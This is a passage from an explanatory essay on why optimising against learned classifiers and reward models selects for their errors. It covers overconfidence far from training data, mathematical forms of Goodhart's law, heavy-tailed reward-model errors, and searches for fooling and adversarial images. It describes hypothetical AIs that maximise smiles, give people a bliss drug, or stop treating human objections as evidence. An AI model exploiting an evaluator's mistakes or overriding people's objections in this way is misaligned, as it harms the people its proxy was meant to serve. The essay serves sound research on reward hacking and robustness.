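Suppose now that s measures pleasure instead of smile strength, and that the person on the permanent bliss drug is at s = 10. The rising classifier puts the probability that this person is happy very close to 100%, and the falling one puts it nearly as close to 0%. The accounts of happiness also disagree about this person, but that disagreement had no effect on either number. The radial basis classifier gives 50% because its uncertainty depends only on distance from the examples. It also gives 50% at s = −10, to somebody in extreme misery, whom a hedonist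 would confidently call unhappy and the other accounts would hardly call happy. For the same reason, it would be no help with a disputed case that resembled the training data.

Hein and colleagues took the radial basis result as showing that a classifier can have low confidence far from its training data, and they called a similar guarantee for neural networks a very important open problem. Others have since found partial answers. For example, *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) treats the last layer's weights as uncertain, and *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023), by Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, adds a "none of these" class whose score outgrows all the others.

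### Rescaling the scores, refusing to answer and averaging

Temperature rescaling can make a classifier less confident, but still lets it approach certainty far from its training data. It divides every raw score by a number T before the softmax step. Developers commonly use it to improve calibration, and it can work well on familiar inputs. With T = 2, the rising smile classifier gives 88.1% at s = 2 instead of 98.2%. But its lead, though halved, still grows without limit, so the classifier reaches its former near-certainty at s = 20 instead of s = 10. Rescaling also never changes which of two inputs has the higher "happy" score in a two-class classifier, so an optimiser would search in the same direction as before.

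A reject option lets a system decline to answer when its confidence is below some threshold. This catches inputs near the boundary between two classes, where the scores are close, but inputs far enough from the training data pass any threshold. In the smile example, a 99% threshold would be worse than none, because the system would decline every photograph in the training range and accept any smile stronger than about 2.3.

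Developers could also train several networks and treat disagreement between them as a warning. *Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) examines this and other common ways of estimating uncertainty. It considers what happens when only one feature of the input increases, which is closer to what an optimiser does when it pushes one variable to an extreme. Under mild conditions, the uncertainty of a ReLU classifier settles at a fixed level as the feature grows, and Ulmer and Cinà proved that the same happens when the predictions of several networks are averaged. For example, if three of five networks become certain of "happy" and two of "not happy", the average probability of "happy" stays at 60% however much further the feature increases. If all five become certain of the same answer, the average is as overconfident as any one of them.

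### Inputs that cannot grow for ever

The theorem assumes that inputs can grow without limit, but most real inputs cannot. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 1, and Hein and colleagues acknowledged that their theorem does not directly apply to images. A real face can smile only so widely, although a drawing can exaggerate the smile further. Text fits the assumption even less well, because a sentence cannot be multiplied by ten.

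They tested how far out the effect begins by scaling up images of random noise and finding the smallest factor α at which a network reached 99.9% confidence. The median was 1.5 for a classifier of handwritten digits, about 8 and 10 for two classifiers of small photographs, and 28 for a classifier of house numbers. Training the networks to be unsure about noise raised α on three of the four data sets but did not remove the effect.

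Most of the brightened images were not valid pictures, so the researchers then clipped every pixel value to the range from 0 to 1. The normally trained networks still classified between 98.7% and 99.9% of the clipped images with more than 95% confidence. When uniform noise is brightened by a factor of 8, clipping leaves nearly nine in ten pixel values at their maximum, so the image would look white with scattered darker specks. The high confidence on clipped images is an experimental finding that the theorem does not explain, because a clipped image is no longer on the ray.

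Hein and colleagues got even higher confidence with a more direct search. They started from noise images, on which average confidence ranged from 46% for the digit classifier to 83% for one of the photograph classifiers. They then used gradient ascent to change each pixel by at most 0.3, staying within the valid range, and average confidence rose to 100%, after rounding, on all four data sets. An optimiser can therefore make these networks give near-certain classifications of meaningless images without leaving the space of valid images, let alone going to infinity.

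### Normalisation and attention

The proof also fails for networks that are not made of straight pieces, including the transformers behind current language models and most reward models. In transformers, attention multiplies parts of the input by weights that depend on the input, so no fixed linear formula applies. Layer normalisation subtracts the average of a layer's values and divides the result by their spread. If an input becomes ten times larger, the first layer's values and their spread both become about ten times larger, so the division cancels most of the change.

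Rashid and colleagues proved that confidence can tend to 1 only if one class's score exceeds the others by an amount that grows without limit. They concluded that layer normalisation prevents this by keeping the values in later layers bounded. Batch normalisation does not keep them bounded. In ordinary use it rescales by fixed numbers stored during training, so a brighter input still produces larger values in later layers.

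A bounded lead can still be large enough to make a classifier almost certain. Layer normalisation over 1,024 values produces a vector with a geometric length of 32. If the weights for "happy" and "not happy" differ by a vector of length 1, the lead can be as large as 32. The confidence would then be within about one part in 80 trillion of certainty, so the limit hardly helps an evaluator that has to recognise nonsense.

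Ziomek and colleagues proved a stronger result about trained networks. They studied infinitely wide networks, for which training has an exact solution. The prediction for a new input is a weighted sum over the training examples, and each example's weight depends on its similarity to the new input, as measured by the neural tangent kernel. The kernel measures how much a small training step on one input would change the output for another. In fully connected ReLU networks without normalisation, this similarity can grow with the size of the new input, and some training sets make the average prediction grow without limit. A single layer normalisation anywhere in the network bounds the similarity, and therefore bounds the average prediction for every training set. They extended the guarantee to many other designs, including ones with attention, provided the network starts with a linear layer followed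 by layer normalisation.

The guarantee concerns the average over random starting weights, for networks trained to minimise squared error. Classifiers usually minimise cross-entropy, so it does not directly cover them. Ziomek and colleagues also proved that layer normalisation alone does not bound the outputs, because some of the weights that fit the training data equally well can still make them arbitrarily large. The bound therefore depends on training to avoid those weights.

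In Ziomek and colleagues' experiments with small networks, the outputs of normalised networks soon levelled off outside the training data, much like the smile classifier that stays at 98.2%. This helped in one practical test, where networks were trained on proteins below a certain surface area. Among larger proteins, networks with layer normalisation explained about 50% of the variation in a structural measurement, and the network without it explained 31%. Within the original size range, the figures were about 60% and 58%. But Ziomek and colleagues point out that a bounded prediction can still be wrong. For example, a happiness evaluator that levels off at 98.2% is badly wrong about a molecular smiley.

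### Most strange inputs make a network less sure

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence against the view that networks are generally overconfident on unfamiliar data. It reports tests on data such as blurred photographs, sketches of familiar objects and product reviews by new groups of customers. Across eight data sets, the further the new data were from the training data, the closer the predictions came to the best single answer a network could give without seeing the input. For a classifier, that answer is the mix of labels in the training set. A happiness classifier trained on equal numbers of happy and unhappy people would drift towards 50% "happy". One trained on an album in which 90% of people are happy would drift towards 90%, giving users little warning that the input was unfamiliar.

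Kang and colleagues traced this to the networks' inner layers. Unfamiliar inputs matched the learned weights poorly and produced smaller values in the later layers, so the constants there dominated the output. This is compatible with the theorem about rays, which concerns inputs that grow until the constants no longer matter, because a blurred or sketched photograph can be unfamiliar without having unusually large input values.

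They also report two exceptions. One was a network that estimates people's ages from their faces. When the researchers blurred the pictures, its predictions moved towards the average, as expected, but when they added specks of random noise, the estimated ages went up. They suspected that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

The other exception was a digit classifier tested on adversarial examples. These were further from the training data than ordinary digits by the researchers' measure, but the classifier's predictions moved away from the average answer instead of towards it, and the values in its inner layers became larger. Kang and colleagues suggest that the adversarial search had pushed the inputs into closer agreement with the network's weights. One small classifier and one simple attack are weak evidence for a general mechanism, but the explanation is plausible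 because a search for high scores favours inputs that match the weights, which a random input would do only by chance.

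## Why selecting for a high score selects for error: the mathematics of Goodhart's law

The harm from searching for high scores depends on how large the evaluator's mistakes are and where they occur. The mathematics of Goodhart's law describes this relationship in simple models where every option has a true value and a score.

### Four forms of the law

Manheim and Garrabrant classify failures by what breaks the link between the proxy and the goal.

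In the regressional form of Goodhart's law, the score is the true value plus noise, so selecting for a high score also selects for noise. The happiest-looking of 1,000 party photographs probably shows a guest who is happy and was also photographed at a flattering moment.

In the extremal form of Goodhart's law, the proxy tracks the goal in ordinary cases but not at extreme scores. In ordinary photographs, people with wider smiles tend to be happier, but the widest smile a search can find may belong to a cartoon character, which has no feelings.

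The causal form of Goodhart's law arises when an intervention changes how the proxy relates to the goal. Happiness makes people smile, but a photographer who tells everyone to say "cheese" gets smiles without making anyone happier.

The adversarial form of Goodhart's law needs another agent with its own goals. For example, if an employer pays a bonus to staff whom an office camera scores as happy, employees will learn to grin at the camera.

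The regressional and extremal forms matter most here because they require only selection. A search through a fixed collection of photographs changes nobody's mood and faces no opponent, but it can still pick a photograph that the classifier scores too highly. The causal form also applies when an optimiser acts on people, for example by drugging them.

In the extremal form, further searching can do harm. Suppose a person's true happiness is p − p³/100, where p is the pleasure they feel, and the evaluator has learned the simpler rule that happiness equals p. Everyone in its training data has p between −2 and 2, where the two formulas differ by at most 0.08. True happiness peaks near p = 5.8 and falls back to zero at p = 10, but the score keeps rising. Raising p to 5 therefore makes people much happier, but continuing to 12 leaves them less happy than they were at the start.

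### The best of a thousand

The regressional form is milder, at least in its textbook version. Let the true value V and the error X be independent, each following a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1), and let the score be

S = V + X

The variances add to 2, so the standard deviation of the score is √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 3.24, so the best of 1,000 options scores 3.24 × 1.41, or about 4.6, on average. V and X have the same distribution and contribute equally to the sum, so on average half of that score is true value and half is error.

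So a person who scores 4.6 for happiness has a true happiness of about 2.3. This is disappointing, but it is still higher than about 99% of people. An owner who could see true happiness directly would do better, at 3.24, but one who can see only the score has no better rule than to take the highest. More generally, for normal distributions centred on zero, the expected true value of an option with score s is

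s × (variance of V) / (variance of V + variance of X)

If the error has three times the variance of the true value, only a quarter of a high score reflects true value, on average. Searching more options does not shrink that fraction. In the original example, the best of a million options has an average score of 6.9 and an average true value of 3.4. Under these assumptions, more optimisation always brings more true value, though less than the score suggests.

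### Errors of different sizes

So far the error has had the same variance for every option. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an article on a reference site about AI alignment, gives an example in which the variance differs. Someone chooses among ten actions using noisy estimates of their value. Five actions are worth $10 each, and the noise in their estimates has a standard deviation of $2. The other five lose $20 each, and their noise has a standard deviation of $100. One of the bad actions gets the highest estimate about nine times in ten.

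Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse. Even if each estimate is right on average, the highest one probably contains an upward error, and the noisiest estimates have the best chance of being highest. Yudkowsky coined the term "Goodhart's curse" for the same effect when an AI optimises a proxy for human values. The AI searches for high scores, and a disproportionate number of them lie where the evaluator is least reliable, so it can exploit the evaluator's mistakes without malice and without recognising them as mistakes.

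The Bayesian remedy is to discount high estimates according to how noisy they are. Suppose the chooser knows how noisy each group's estimates are, and knows that the actions' values have a mean of −$5 and a standard deviation of $15. If the chooser treats those values as normally distributed, an estimate of $100 from the noisy group implies a true value of about −$3, while an estimate of $12 from the precise group implies about $12, so the chooser picks the right action. This works only if the chooser knows which estimates are noisy. Arbital points out that a wide search will tend to find options whose noise the chooser has underestimated. Learned classifiers are especially vulnerable to this because many are most confident far from their training data.

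More knowledge can even make things worse. Arbital describes an AI whose programmers define human values by reference to human brains. While the AI is unsure what the definition implies, it treats people's objections as evidence. Later it scans a brain, becomes certain that the definition recommends giving everyone heroin, and no longer treats their objections as evidence. The remaining error is in the definition, so no further evidence about brains would correct it.

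According to Arbital, nobody has convincingly worked out the exact conditions for the curse, and the normal-distribution example is one case where picking the top score is still the best strategy. Arbital also notes that making people truly happy would produce more smiles than usual, but an AI that maximised smiles would produce molecular smileys and hardly any happiness.

### Heavy-tailed errors

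Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, worked out one set of conditions. Their results depend on how often very large errors occur. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function as x grows. Financial returns are a standard example. The normal distribution is light-tailed because its extremes become rare very quickly.

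When the true value and the error are both normally distributed, a high score usually comes from a moderately large amount of each. In the example above, a true value of 2.3 with an error of 2.3 is about 200 times as likely as a true value of 0 with an error of 4.6. When the error is heavy-tailed, a very high score most likely comes from an enormous error alone. The option then came top because of its error, so its true value is about the same as that of an option picked at random.

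Kwa and colleagues proved that if the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value of the options that pass returns to the average for all options as the required score rises. They call this catastrophic Goodhart. They also proved that if the error is independent and its tail is light enough, and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the options that pass grows without limit.

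The table compares three types of error, and the true value is standard normal in each case. The heavy-tailed error follows Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which Kwa and colleagues use as an illustration.

| Error | Best of 1,000: score | True value | Best of 1,000,000: score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, variance 1 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 6.9 | 3.4 |
| Normal, variance 3 | 6.5 | 1.6 | 9.7 | 2.4 |
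| Student's t, variance 3 | 14 | 0.35 | 140 | 0.03 |

The last two errors have the same variance, so a developer who measured only the typical size of the evaluator's mistakes could not tell them apart. With the heavy-tailed error, increasing the number of options from a thousand to a million multiplies the score by ten and removes nearly all of the remaining true value.

Very little optimisation pressure is enough to produce high average scores of this kind. Suppose a model behaves as usual except that one in every 100,000 outputs has an error above a million. With the heavy-tailed error in the table, this raises the average score by about 15 but moves the model only about 0.0003 nats from where it started, so a penalty on KL divergence does not rule it out. Kwa and colleagues add that training would not necessarily produce this behaviour, and that capping the score prevents this kind of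 failure.

### The tails of two reward models

Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, one built on the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia and the other the 7-billion-parameter Starling. Scores were roughly normally distributed when the Pythia model rated 30,000 sequences of random tokens (words and word fragments) and when Starling rated 16,000 texts written by a chat model. Starling's scores for random sequences were harder to interpret, because one plot contained an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail, but another estimate was consistent with a light tail.

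Random samples reveal little about rare extremes, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one they found scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for ordinary answers, but the chat model would almost never write it. Using it for 1% of answers would require a divergence of more than 13 nats from the chat model and raise the average score by only about 0.02.

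This is moderately good evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in these two models, but it does not rule it out, because the search covered very few of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences. We can also infer little about other reward models from two small models of that period.

### When the error depends on the true value

Reward models should be safe to optimise if their errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, but Gao, Schulman and Hilton had already found that quality eventually falls when a search optimises against a small reward model. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent.

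They give a simple case in which dependence is enough. True happiness follows a standard normal distribution. The evaluator is exactly right about anyone more than one standard deviation above or below the average. For everyone in between, it adds a normally distributed error with a variance of 4. The error averages zero at every level of happiness and has a light tail.

About one person in 800 scores above 6 because of an error, while only about one in a billion is actually that happy. Almost everyone with a very high score is therefore only moderately happy, with a true happiness of no more than 1, however high the score. As the required score rises, their true happiness tends to 1, not to 0 as Kwa and colleagues say, because the happiest people in the middle group need the smallest error to reach a given score. Even so, the search stops finding happier people long before it stops finding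 higher scores.

An evaluator of a vague concept could plausibly have errors like these if it learns the clear cases at either extreme well and the disputed cases in between badly. A search for the highest score would then lead to the disputed cases, because the large errors are there.

In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) gives an even smaller example, in which a model has only three possible outputs. Each output has a probability of being acceptable to people and a score for an irrelevant feature that the reward model mistakenly rewards. The reward gives acceptability a weight of 60% and the irrelevant feature a weight of 40%. For happiness, the outputs might be three ways to cheer somebody up: dinner with friends, an evening of television, and the permanent bliss drug. The drug's acceptability could then be the share of people who would agree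 that the person taking it is happy.

| Output | How often the model produces it | Acceptability | Irrelevant feature | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dinner | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Television | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Drug | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Before optimisation, the reward looks like a good proxy. Its correlation with acceptability across the model's outputs is about 0.88, because it ranks the two common outputs correctly and the third is rare. The average acceptability is 0.743.

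Training then multiplies each output's probability by e^(reward/λ) and rescales the results to sum to 1. A smaller λ means harder optimisation. Gans proves that acceptability falls towards 0.4 as λ approaches zero. Working through the intermediate steps shows that it rises before it falls.

| λ | Share of outputs that are the drug | Average reward | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
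| 0.1 | 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.035 | 7% | 0.619 | 0.862 |
| 0.01 | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| Approaching 0 | 100% | 0.640 | 0.4 |

At first the optimiser mostly replaces television with dinner, which is a real improvement. Once television has almost gone, the optimiser can raise the reward further only by replacing dinner with the drug. Between λ = 0.035 and the limit, acceptability falls by 0.462 while the reward rises by just 0.021, so a developer who watched only the reward would see slow, steady progress.

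This example is constructed, and a small change to its numbers could change the result. If the drug's irrelevant feature had scored 0.9 instead of 1.0, the drug's reward would have been 0.60, and hard optimisation would have selected dinner. The example shows that a strong correlation on ordinary outputs does not guarantee a good result after optimisation, because that result depends on which single output scores highest.

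### A proxy that leaves something out

An evaluator may also measure some things accurately and ignore others that people value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model this without any randomness. In their model, the world has several attributes, and people prefer more of each. Every attribute uses some of the same limited resources and has a lowest possible level. A machine gradually changes the world to maximise a proxy that counts only some of the attributes.

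Their first theorem is that if the world settles at the machine's optimum, every attribute the proxy leaves out is at its lowest possible level. If any were higher, the machine could lower it, use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy counts, and get a higher score.

This need not be bad, since the omitted attributes might matter little or have a tolerable minimum. Their second theorem therefore adds a condition, compactness. It requires that, for any level of true value, however low, continuing to change the world in any one direction must eventually either exceed the available resources or make the world worse than that level. When this condition holds and some omitted attribute can fall far enough, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes true value below any given level. Without compactness, this result fails for at least one incomplete proxy. One common reason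 for compactness is that each attribute has diminishing returns.

The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, accepts the first theorem but argues that compactness is the wrong condition. One of his examples has two attributes, happiness x and beauty y. True value is x + y, neither attribute can fall below 0, and resources limit the world to

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

The best possible world has about 3.32 each of happiness and beauty, for a total of 6.64. A machine that maximises happiness alone ends with 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. If the world started with 3 of each, its true value falls from 6 to 4.25, but if it started with 2 of each, its true value rises from 4 to 4.25, even though the proxy is incomplete.

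Compactness holds in both cases, so it is too weak a condition to explain why only one of them ends badly. The second theorem applies only if beauty can fall far enough, and the minimum of 0 prevents that here. If beauty could fall to −1, the machine would end with a total of about 3.3, and even the poorer world would lose.

Compactness is also too strong a condition, because it excludes any measure of value with a lower limit. With such a limit, the states at least that good include every feasible state, and these extend without end in some directions, so they don't form a compact set. But a proxy can do harm even when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

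Neth proposes a condition called Actual Balance, which holds when some omitted attribute is above its minimum today and every possible world with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's. Together with the first theorem, this implies that optimising the proxy eventually leaves the world worse than it started. The condition also gives the right answer in both versions of the example. A world without beauty is worth at most 4.25, so the condition holds when the starting value is 6 but fails when it is 4.

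Actual Balance comes close to assuming the conclusion, since it is the direct assumption that losing the omitted attribute would be worse than doing nothing. But people can judge whether it is true in a particular case. It also suits vague concepts better than compactness does, because it doesn't require a numerical measure of value. People only have to rank today's world above the worlds without the omitted attribute, and can leave other comparisons open. People who disagree about whether someone on the bliss drug is happy might still agree that a world with nothing but drugged bliss would be worse than the present one.

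Both conditions concern the long run, and neither predicts how soon the harm begins. The first theorem also assumes competition for resources. This assumption is reasonable for a machine that reorganises a society to produce smiles, but less so for a search over images, where a wider smile uses up nothing that a genuine expression needs.

A proxy can fail in a similar way when it counts everything but gives one item slightly the wrong weight. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that can either stay at an intermediate goal, which is useful only as a means, or move on to a final goal that is valuable in itself. The proxy gives a large reward M for reaching the final goal, but mistakenly gives M/20 for each step spent at the intermediate one. Moving on commits the agent to a very long wait in an ordinary state, so staying has the higher average proxy reward.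 A small error of this kind could lead a system to keep making someone richer forever, although the money was only meant to help make them happy.

### Knowing only that the proxy is wrong

*All I know is Goodhart*, by Stuart Armstrong, shows that building knowledge of Goodhart's law into an optimiser may not be enough to change its behaviour. Suppose an AI represents the true value of each policy as its score plus an unknown error. With no information about the direction of the error, it assigns every possible pattern of errors, W, the same probability as its mirror image, −W. These errors cancel on average, so the expected true value of every policy equals its score. An AI that maximises expected value will therefore choose the policy with the highest score, just as it would if the score were perfect.

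The following table shows an example with one pattern of errors and its mirror image.

| Policy | Smile score | Happiness under W | Happiness under −W | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave people alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate effort | 5 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Maximise smiles | 10 | −5 | 25 | 10 |

The AI maximises smiles because it assigns equal probability to a disaster and a wonderful surprise. People consider a disaster more likely, so when they call smiles a poor proxy for happiness, they mean that maximising smiles would turn out badly.

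Armstrong turns this into a single extra fact: maximising the proxy produces less true value than some default policy, such as leaving people alone. Rearranged, this says

W(default) − W(maximise) > score(maximise) − score(default)

In the example, the right-hand side is 10. The left-hand side is 15 for W and −15 for its mirror image, so only W remains possible. The AI now expects 0, 4 and −5 from the three policies, so it chooses moderate effort. Armstrong adds that the restriction tightens as the AI becomes more capable, because a more capable AI can reach a higher maximum score, which increases the right-hand side.

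A commenter on the post objected that the extra fact concerns only one policy. Suppose there is a fourth policy, completely different from the others, with a smile score of 9.9. If its error is unrelated to that of the maximising policy, the AI still considers the score as likely to be too high as too low, so it expects a true value of 9.9 and chooses that policy. To avoid this, the AI would need to know which policies are likely to share the same error. It might know, for instance, that any policy producing smiles without people is suspect.

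Another commenter described a case where knowing that the proxy will fail does not help the AI decide when to stop. The true value is x + 2y, the proxy is x, and limited resources keep x + y from exceeding 20. At the start, x = 2 and y = 10, so the true value is 22. As x rises to 10, the true value rises to 30. After that, each additional unit of x displaces a unit of y, and the true value falls to 20 by the time x reaches 20. The loss would have begun immediately if resources had been fully used at the start, and would never have begun if they were unlimited, but an AI that sees only x cannot tell these cases apart.

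## Experiments that search for images a classifier is sure about

Image classifiers are convenient for testing these ideas because researchers can run a search to its end and look at the result. In some experiments, they search for adversarial examples close to real pictures. In others, they start from noise or a blank image and search for the image that scores highest for a chosen class.

### Small changes to real pictures

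Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the change to a picture that most increased a network's prediction error. Changes that people could hardly see were enough to make the network misclassify the picture. The same change could also make a second network, trained on different pictures, misclassify it.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced a much faster method and proposed an explanation. The method calculates whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the network's error, then moves every value by the same small amount, ε, in that direction. In the paper's best-known example, a network labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence before the change and "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence after it.

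The explanation starts with a classifier that only multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the products. If a picture has n values and the weights have an average size of m, the method changes the score by

ε × m × n

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If the change to each value (ε) and the average size of the weights (m) are both 0.01, a linear classifier's score moves by about 15 when every change pushes it in the same direction. With two classes, that is enough to turn 99.9% confidence in one answer into 99.9% confidence in the other. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and typically move the score by only about 0.04. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave similarly because designers make them nearly linear to ease training.

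In one test, Goodfellow and colleagues changed the brightness of pixels in handwritten digits by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, which left the digits readable. A neural network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. They also tried a radial basis function network, whose scores fall as an image gets further from its examples. It misclassified 55.4% of the altered digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%.

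An adversarial search of this kind stays close to a real photograph and succeeds as soon as the classifier gives the wrong label. An optimiser that maximises a happiness detector's "happy" score can instead produce anything it is capable of producing, and it continues until it cannot find a higher score. A search that starts without a photograph and looks for the highest score for one chosen class imitates that optimiser more closely.

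### Breeding pictures from noise

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, ran this kind of search against two networks, LeNet and AlexNet. LeNet reads handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, and got 0.94% of its test digits wrong. AlexNet sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a collection with 1.3 million training pictures, and its first guess was wrong 42.6% of the time. The researchers had hoped the search would produce recognisable pictures.

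Their evolutionary algorithm keeps the highest-scoring picture found so far for each class. At each step it picks one of these pictures at random, mutates it and runs the network on the result. If the new picture scores higher for any class than the one kept for that class, it replaces it. The algorithm needs only the network's scores. Mutating a picture evolved for one kind of lizard can eventually produce the highest-scoring picture for another kind.

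The researchers stored the pictures in two ways. The direct encoding stores each pixel value separately and starts from random values, so its pictures look like television static. The indirect encoding stores a small network that takes a pixel's position and returns its colour. This network combines functions such as sine waves and bell curves, so it tends to produce symmetrical or repeating patterns, and one mutation can alter the whole picture. Visitors to the website Picbreeder had already used this encoding to breed recognisable pictures by choosing the ones they liked, so the search could also have produced recognisable pictures if the scores had led it to them.

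The search succeeded quickly on digits. Median confidence reached 99.99% within 200 generations with either encoding, although the images looked nothing like handwritten digits.

ImageNet was harder for the direct encoding. After 20,000 generations, the network's median confidence in its images was 21.59%, although confidence passed 99% for 45 of the 1,000 classes. With the indirect encoding, median confidence reached 88.11% after 5,000 generations, about the same as for real photographs. Many of these images were unrecognisable even though they scored at least 99.99%. A few, such as those for chain-link fence and strawberry, resembled their class once a viewer knew the label.

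The search was less successful for cats and dogs than for most other classes. Nguyen and colleagues suggested that the network had learned cats and dogs better because it had seen more pictures of them. They also suggested that ImageNet has so many breeds that a picture scoring well for one spaniel also scores well for similar breeds, which lowers the softmax probability of each. If the second explanation is right, a detector with only the classes "happy" and "not happy" would lack this protection.

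Gradient ascent also produced mostly unrecognisable pictures that the classifier labelled with 99.99% confidence. Adding a penalty on extreme pixel values made the pictures more recognisable and slightly lowered the confidence.

Goodfellow and colleagues called the evolutionary search "overkill", except perhaps on ImageNet. They fed random noise to a digit classifier, and it gave some digit a probability above 50% in 98.35% of cases, with an average confidence of 92.8%. But about two thirds of the values in that noise lay outside the range of real pixels, so the inputs were not valid pictures. The network also favoured some classes, so 45.3% of the false digits were fives and none were eights. To reach one particular class, as an optimiser must, they added a single gradient step to the noise. Against a classifier of small photographs, one step always worked for frogs and trucks but only 24.7%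 of the time for aeroplanes.

### Repeated parts and shared mistakes

Many of the patterned ImageNet pictures repeated one element, such as the buttons of a remote control. When Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the copies by hand, the network's confidence fell slightly in many pictures. The extra copies had therefore raised the score, even though no real remote control has so many rows of buttons. The researchers concluded that the network had learned parts and textures more than the overall structure of objects. A happiness detector with the same weakness might score a picture of many grins above a picture of one happy person.

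They next tested whether the pictures would also fool other networks. Two ImageNet networks that differed only in their random starting weights gave the same label to 64.4% of the patterned pictures on average, far above the 0.1% expected by chance. Both were at least 99% confident about only 6.1% of them. AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which have different designs, agreed on only about one picture in five.

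Requiring several networks to agree did not stop the search either. The researchers averaged the scores of three networks with different designs and evolved pictures to raise that average. After 4,000 generations, the average confidence was at least 90% for pictures in 231 classes, and the median confidence was 65.2%.

### Retraining on the fooling images

Nguyen and colleagues also tested the remedy that Taylor and colleagues later discussed, which is to label what the search finds and train again. They added a new class, "fooling images", for patterned pictures that had fooled the network, retrained the network, and ran the search on it again.

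Retraining on fooling images did not help the digit classifier. The search still found unrecognisable pictures that the classifier labelled with 99.99% confidence. After 15 rounds of searching and retraining, fooling images made up a quarter of the training set, and new ones were as easy to find as before.

Retraining helped a great deal on ImageNet. The researchers added 9,000 fooling images, about seven times as many as in an ordinary class, and trained a new network. Median confidence in newly evolved pictures fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. They suspected that patterned pictures are easier to tell apart from photographs than from pen strokes.

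But the new network had partly learned to recognise the encoding. It put 45 of 70 recognisable Picbreeder pictures in the "fooling images" class, although it had not been trained on pictures like them. A developer who repaired a happiness detector this way might teach it to reject drawings, including drawings of happy people. The test also gives little evidence about searches that produce a different style of picture.

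### Why unrecognisable pictures score highly

Nguyen and colleagues explain that, to separate starfish from 999 other classes, a classifier needs only features that starfish pictures have and the others lack, such as orange against the blue of water, rather than everything that makes up a starfish. One of the evolved pictures had these colours, and another, labelled "baseball", had red stitching on white. Different runs found different pictures for the same class, so there were many such shortcuts. Nothing in the search favours adding the rest of the animal unless doing so raises the score.

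Such a classifier learns the probability of a label given a picture, but not the probability of the picture itself. A generative model learns both, so it could in principle assign a low probability to a picture unlike its training data and reduce its confidence in the label. But when Goodfellow and colleagues tested one generative model of digits on adversarial examples, its error rate was 97.5%. This shows that a generative model can be vulnerable, although the test used altered digits, which are much less strange than evolved static.

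Goodfellow's linearity account explains why the scores get so high. Many small changes to the pixels, each in the direction of the weights, add up to a large change in the score, whether or not they form an object. The account also explains some of the shared mistakes, because networks trained on the same task learn similar weights. When a deep network and a simple linear classifier both misclassified an adversarial digit, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. When the deep network and a radial basis network both misclassified one, they agreed 54.3% of the time.

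In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed that many of these patterns are real evidence that people do not use. They altered training pictures so that a network classified a dog, for example, as a cat, and then labelled those pictures "cat". To a person, every label looked wrong. A new network trained only on these pictures still classified unaltered photographs far better than chance, so the faint patterns must carry information about real cats.

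These accounts are compatible, because the same pattern can separate the classes in real photographs, add to the score nearly linearly, and mean nothing to a person. The third is the most troublesome for an evaluator of happiness, since more photographs of the same kind would support the pattern rather than reveal that it means nothing to people.

### Newer networks and nearly blank images

In *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) repeated the 2014 experiment on AlexNet and two later networks, ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B/16. Their AlexNet results were close to the originals, at 90.8% for patterned pictures and 25.9% for raw pixels.

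A simpler search starts with a black image, picks one colour value of one pixel at random, and replaces it with a random value. It keeps the change if the target class's probability rises. It makes 50,000 attempts for each class. The finished images look like scattered coloured dots, with 1% to 4% of the pixels changed.

| Search (attempts per class) | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
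| Patterns (2,000) | 90.8% | 51.6% | 79.5% |
| Raw pixels (8,000) | 25.9% | 28.7% | 95.1% |
| Patterns (50,000) | 99.2% | 81.8% | 92.4% |
| Raw pixels (50,000) | 99.9% | 79.5% | 99.5% |
| Dots on black (50,000) | 96.9% | 98.0% | 99.6% |

The figures are median confidence across the 1,000 classes. They show that whether AlexNet seemed to resist raw pixels in 2014 depended on how long the search ran. ViT-B/16 was the easiest to fool with raw pixels or dots. ResNet-50 was the hardest to fool with either of the older searches, but not with the dots. The medians don't reflect some failed searches. With the dots, AlexNet's average confidence was only 75.4%, while ViT-B/16's was 99.4%, so nearly every ViT-B/16 class was vulnerable.

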